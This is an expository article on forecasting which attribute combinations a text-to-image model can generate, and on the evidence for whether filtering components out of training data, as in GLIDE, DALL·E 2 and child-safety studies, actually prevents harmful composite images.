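The simplest rule predicts the base rate, which is the share of correct images in the calibration half. A second rule multiplies the accuracies of the separate values. To forecast success on blue cows, the evaluator would have to measure these accuracies on other blue objects and on cows in other colours, because measuring them on blue cows would mean generating the images first. A third rule counts the seen combinations that contain each value and uses the calibration results to convert these counts into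 a probability.

The pair count is zero for every unseen combination, so a frequency rule would have to use the geometric mean of the two attributes' individual counts, as Wiedemer and colleagues did for CLIP. The evaluator could also add some rare pairs to the test and report their results separately.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, where lower is better, splits into two parts. If the forecast probability for a combination is p and a share s of its images are correct, the score is

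(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The term (p − s)² is the forecaster's error. The term s(1 − s) comes from chance differences between images, and no forecast for the combination as a whole can remove it.

The five combinations below are invented as an illustration, as are all the results and forecasts. Each combination has 20 images.

| Combination | Share correct | Base rate | Product of accuracies | Seen combinations per value | Frequency |
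|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cow | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Striped apple | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Glass hammer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Furry teapot | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Square wheel | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.240** | **0.234** | **0.174** | **0.280** |

For the blue cow, the base rate scores (0.60 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. Its average score across the five combinations is 0.240. A forecaster who knew every share in advance would still score 0.160, so the useful range in this example runs from 0.240 down to 0.160.

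The product rule barely beats the base rate. It is exactly right about three combinations and close on the furry teapot, but its forecast of 0.70 for the square wheel cancels almost all of its gains on the others. The rule based on seen combinations scores best because it never misses by more than 0.20, although it is exactly right only once. The frequency rule does worse than a forecast that uses no information about the individual combinations. A correlation can hide this failure, because a rule can rank combinations well and still give probabilities that are much too high.

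Five combinations are far too few to compare the rules reliably. The seen-combinations rule's advantage over the base rate is 0.066 here, with a standard error of about 0.039, and most of that advantage comes from the square wheel. If the differences varied as much across 200 combinations, the standard error would fall to about 0.006. Generating more images of the same five would help much less, because the rules differ in how they treat combinations.

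The same arithmetic shows how much variation between training runs worsens a forecast. In Sethi and colleagues' models of colour and count at 25% coverage, the best constant forecast of count accuracy is 0.382, which gives a Brier score of 0.236. A forecaster who knew each run's accuracy would score between 0.06 and 0.09, depending on how the researchers calculated the standard deviation. At least three-fifths of the 0.236 therefore comes from not knowing which run produced the model. Calibration images from the model under test would supply much of that information, but images from another model trained on the same data might not.

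## Does removing an attribute from the training data put its combinations out of reach?

Developers sometimes want a model that can't produce a harmful combination of attributes, and many try to ensure this by filtering certain images out of the training data. Anyone who relies on such a filter is forecasting that joint accuracy will be close to zero for the combinations it targets.

### Why developers remove a component

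Suppose a developer wants a model that never draws a bicycle in a swimming pool. Deleting every picture of a bicycle in a pool makes the combination unseen, but the model could still produce it by combining what it learned from bicycles on streets and dogs in pools. The developer therefore removes one of the attributes entirely, for example by deleting all pictures of bicycles.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that child-safety organisations recommend removing a component from the training data to help stop users from combining it with others. The image-model company Black Forest Labs likewise says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that filtering can help stop users from "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image".

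The connection test partly supports this reasoning. If no bicycles remain, no seen pair connects "bicycle" to any setting, so the training data don't determine what a bicycle in a pool looks like. The model could still produce one, but success is no longer guaranteed. A single remaining pair would restore the connection, since a bicycle in a pool equals a bicycle on a street, minus a dog on a street, plus a dog in a pool. For an ideal additive model, a nearly complete filter therefore prevents the combination no better than no filter. Real networks need more than one picture, so the forecast depends on how many pictures the filter misses and how much a network can learn from them.

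### A model without people

*GLIDE* (2021) describes an early attempt to remove an attribute from training data. Before releasing a small version of their text-to-image model, OpenAI's researchers used a classifier to remove training images that contained people, tuning it to miss fewer than 1% of them. They checked the images that the classifier passed in a test batch of 1,024 and found no people. They then tried prompts designed to expose failures of the filter, and the model never drew a recognisable human.

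The forecast held for the prompts tested, but the check of the filter doesn't rule out that many images of people got through. Even with no misses in the test batch, up to about 0.3% of the images that passed the filter could have contained people, or 300,000 in every 100 million. The model's failure to draw people suggests that the real number was lower, or that a small model learned little from the images of people that remained.

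The filtered model also lost some harmless abilities. It drew worse orange triangles and recycling symbols than a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data, and it was much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. One possible reason is that most photographs of a calculator in use show a person. However, the two training sets came largely from different sources, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

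### DALL·E 2

A model that can't draw people is of little use for many purposes. OpenAI removed only sexual images and graphic violence from DALL·E 2's training data (*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, 2022). It set the filters to catch as much as possible, even if that meant wrongly removing many images, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the training data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

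To test the filters, OpenAI trained one GLIDE model on the original data and another on the filtered data. The filtered model "generally produced less" of the unwanted content when asked for it, which is a much weaker result than producing none.

Filtering also changed what the model drew by default. The unfiltered model drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had removed 14% of the captions containing "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man".

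OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a collection that had equal numbers of each. Cats then make up two-thirds of the collection, but counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance. Reweighting of this kind brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values. It can't restore variety, though. If the filter removes the only picture of a dog on a sofa, counting the other dogs twice doesn't bring that combination back.

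### Statements from 2026

Companies now describe filtering as one safeguard among several. Black Forest Labs writes that there are "no silver bullets" and adds training after the filtered stage. This training reduced the failures found in safety tests by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of its models, so filtering had evidently left many failures in place. The company also says that its evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards would survive deliberate changes to a model.

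OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) says that safety classifiers help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful training content. Other systems then check requests and finished pictures. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the outcomes for the main model were:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| The model produced an acceptable picture | 77.0% |
| The safeguards blocked the request or picture | 21.9% |
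| A forbidden picture would have reached the user | 1.09% |

These figures describe the whole system, including its blocking of requests. A request may be blocked even if the model could have drawn the picture, so the table can't be used to test predictions about the effect of filtering the training data.

### How many images a filter leaves behind

Okawa and colleagues found that their model needed about 10 images of a blue object before it began to change colours. They argue that developers may not have to remove every example of an attribute if it stays below its critical frequency, where a network has too few examples to learn it. They warn that results from such simple experiments may not transfer to large models.

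To see what this would require, suppose a collection contains 10 million images of bicycles:

| Share of bicycle images detected | Images left |
|---|---|
| 94% | 600,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 99.994% | 600 |

The first row uses a realistic detection rate. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images, and the best found 93.9% of them. The last row uses the upper end of Verma and colleagues' estimated thresholds for imitating a face or an art style, and a 94% filter leaves 1,000 times that many images.

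Running several filters in a row helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because a bicycle that is small, dark or half hidden is likely to get past all of them. If the mistakes were independent, four filters that each caught 94% would leave only about 130 bicycles. An early version of GLIDE's classifier similarly missed people in poor light or behind obstacles.

However, such leftovers may teach a model less than ordinary pictures would. If the filter searches captions too, most of the remaining bicycle images will have captions without the word "bicycle", which makes it harder for the model to connect the word to the object. The 600,000 images may therefore teach the model no more than a far smaller number of clear, labelled ones would. Creţu and colleagues recommend studying which missed images contribute to an unwanted ability, so that developers can concentrate on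 detecting those.

### The number of images or their share

A count may also be the wrong measure. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on collections that differed in size and in the share of images flagged by a safety classifier, which covers nine categories such as weapons and disasters. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit flagged content.

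| Training images | Flagged training images | Share flagged | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000, including repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 flagged images had a larger effect in a small collection than in a large one, while collections with equal shares of flagged images gave similar results. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share matters when the amount of training is fixed. This pattern did not hold for a collection of only 100,000 images, where the rate was 23.5% at a share of 1.2%.

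The forecast for the bicycles can depend on whether we use their count or their share of the training data. In Okawa and colleagues' usual training set of 5,000 images, the critical frequency is 10 images, or 0.2%. The 600,000 bicycles in a collection of a billion images are far above that frequency by count, but they make up only 0.06% of the collection, which is below it.

Verma and colleagues' results suggest that the lower share would not stop a large model from learning to produce bicycles. Stable Diffusion could imitate people and styles that made up less than 0.00003% of its training images, far less than the bicycles' share. But a new face is a small variation on millions of other faces, and a model trained on few images of bicycles might have less to build on. Nobody has measured the critical frequency of a whole category of objects in a large model.

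The problem persists because training collections are still very large. In a summary of the training data for its FLUX 3 model, Black Forest Labs (2026) reports more than a billion images, including "safety-filtered" data. The summary doesn't show how many unwanted images the filters missed.

### What remains at zero

In the first row of Friedrich and colleagues' table, 16.6% of outputs were flagged even though the training data contained no flagged images. The researchers suspected that some images had been missed, so they built a stricter collection by removing everything that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. General false alarms can't explain the result either, because with ordinary prompts about 1% of outputs were flagged whatever the training data.

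They attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to compose flagged content from individually acceptable images. This is plausible, since a model that can draw houses and fires can probably draw a burning house. But they did not trace outputs to specific training images, and the classifier may wrongly flag pictures from suggestive prompts more often than ordinary ones.

The effect of filtering also depended on the category, and was strongest for content with a specific appearance. It was unclear for content that depends on how a viewer interprets the scene, such as whether someone is being humiliated. A filter for bicycles should work better than one for "dangerous situations", which are combinations of ordinary things. But even a bicycle has parts, such as wheels and handlebars, that appear on other objects.

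Text encoders can bring back some of what a filter removes, because developers usually train them separately on other data. When Friedrich and colleagues used an encoder designed to avoid unsafe content, flagged outputs fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, even though the filtered training images were the same. A forecast based only on those images would have missed this drop.

*Pristine Models* (2026) uses the filtered model as the safety standard for other methods, and aims to match it while keeping the quality of a model trained on everything. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that, for broad categories, a filtered model can still produce the removed content at a rate well above zero.

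### Limited protection and lost content

Overall, Creţu and colleagues found that current filters gave limited protection. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing the same kind of abuse, lists as an open problem how to stop a model from combining two individually harmless concepts. It says researchers still need to find out whether partially cleaning the data prevents such combinations.

Their most sensitive detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children in one test set. At that rate, a filter for our 10 million bicycles in a billion images would discard about 347 million images without bicycles. The real loss could be smaller, because every image in the test set showed people, while many images in a general collection don't. When Creţu and colleagues applied the detector to two training collections, it removed about 27% of each.

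The filter also affected harmless subjects that often appear with the removed one. Models trained on one of the two collections had more trouble drawing playgrounds after filtering, probably because few pictures of empty playgrounds remained. The other collection had more pictures without people, and models trained on it could still draw playgrounds.

Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable loss of quality, but they removed only about 1% of their images and used scores averaged over many subjects. Creţu and colleagues' average scores mostly showed no significant change either, and they saw the damage only when they tested related subjects one at a time. A developer who forecasts what a filter will disable should therefore also forecast which neighbouring combinations it will harm.

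### Why inability is harder to establish

One correct picture of a bicycle in a pool proves that a model can produce that combination, but a thousand pictures without a bicycle are much weaker evidence that it can't. If the filter missed some bicycles in the training data, the correct picture doesn't prove that the model recombined anything, but the prediction that the model couldn't produce it was still wrong.

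Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a bicycle. An evaluator who generates 100 pictures has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. With 1,000 pictures the chance is 63%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. But a million similar requests from users would produce about 1,000 bicycles.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the success rate can differ for other prompts. Park and colleagues' models failed to draw combinations from ordinary prompts that they could already draw when prompted differently. Creţu and colleagues point out that testing every possible prompt and starting noise is infeasible, and that current theory can't prove a model incapable either.

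The Brier score is also poorly suited to these forecasts. If a forecaster gives a probability of zero and a share s of the pictures succeeds, the score is s. A success rate of 0.1% therefore scores 0.001, which is almost perfect, even if one such picture would cause serious harm. The logarithmic score, another common penalty, becomes infinite after a single success that the forecaster called impossible. No finite test can justify a forecast of exactly zero, so a developer should state an upper limit. After 3,000 attempts without a success, for example, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1% for that model and that mix of prompts.
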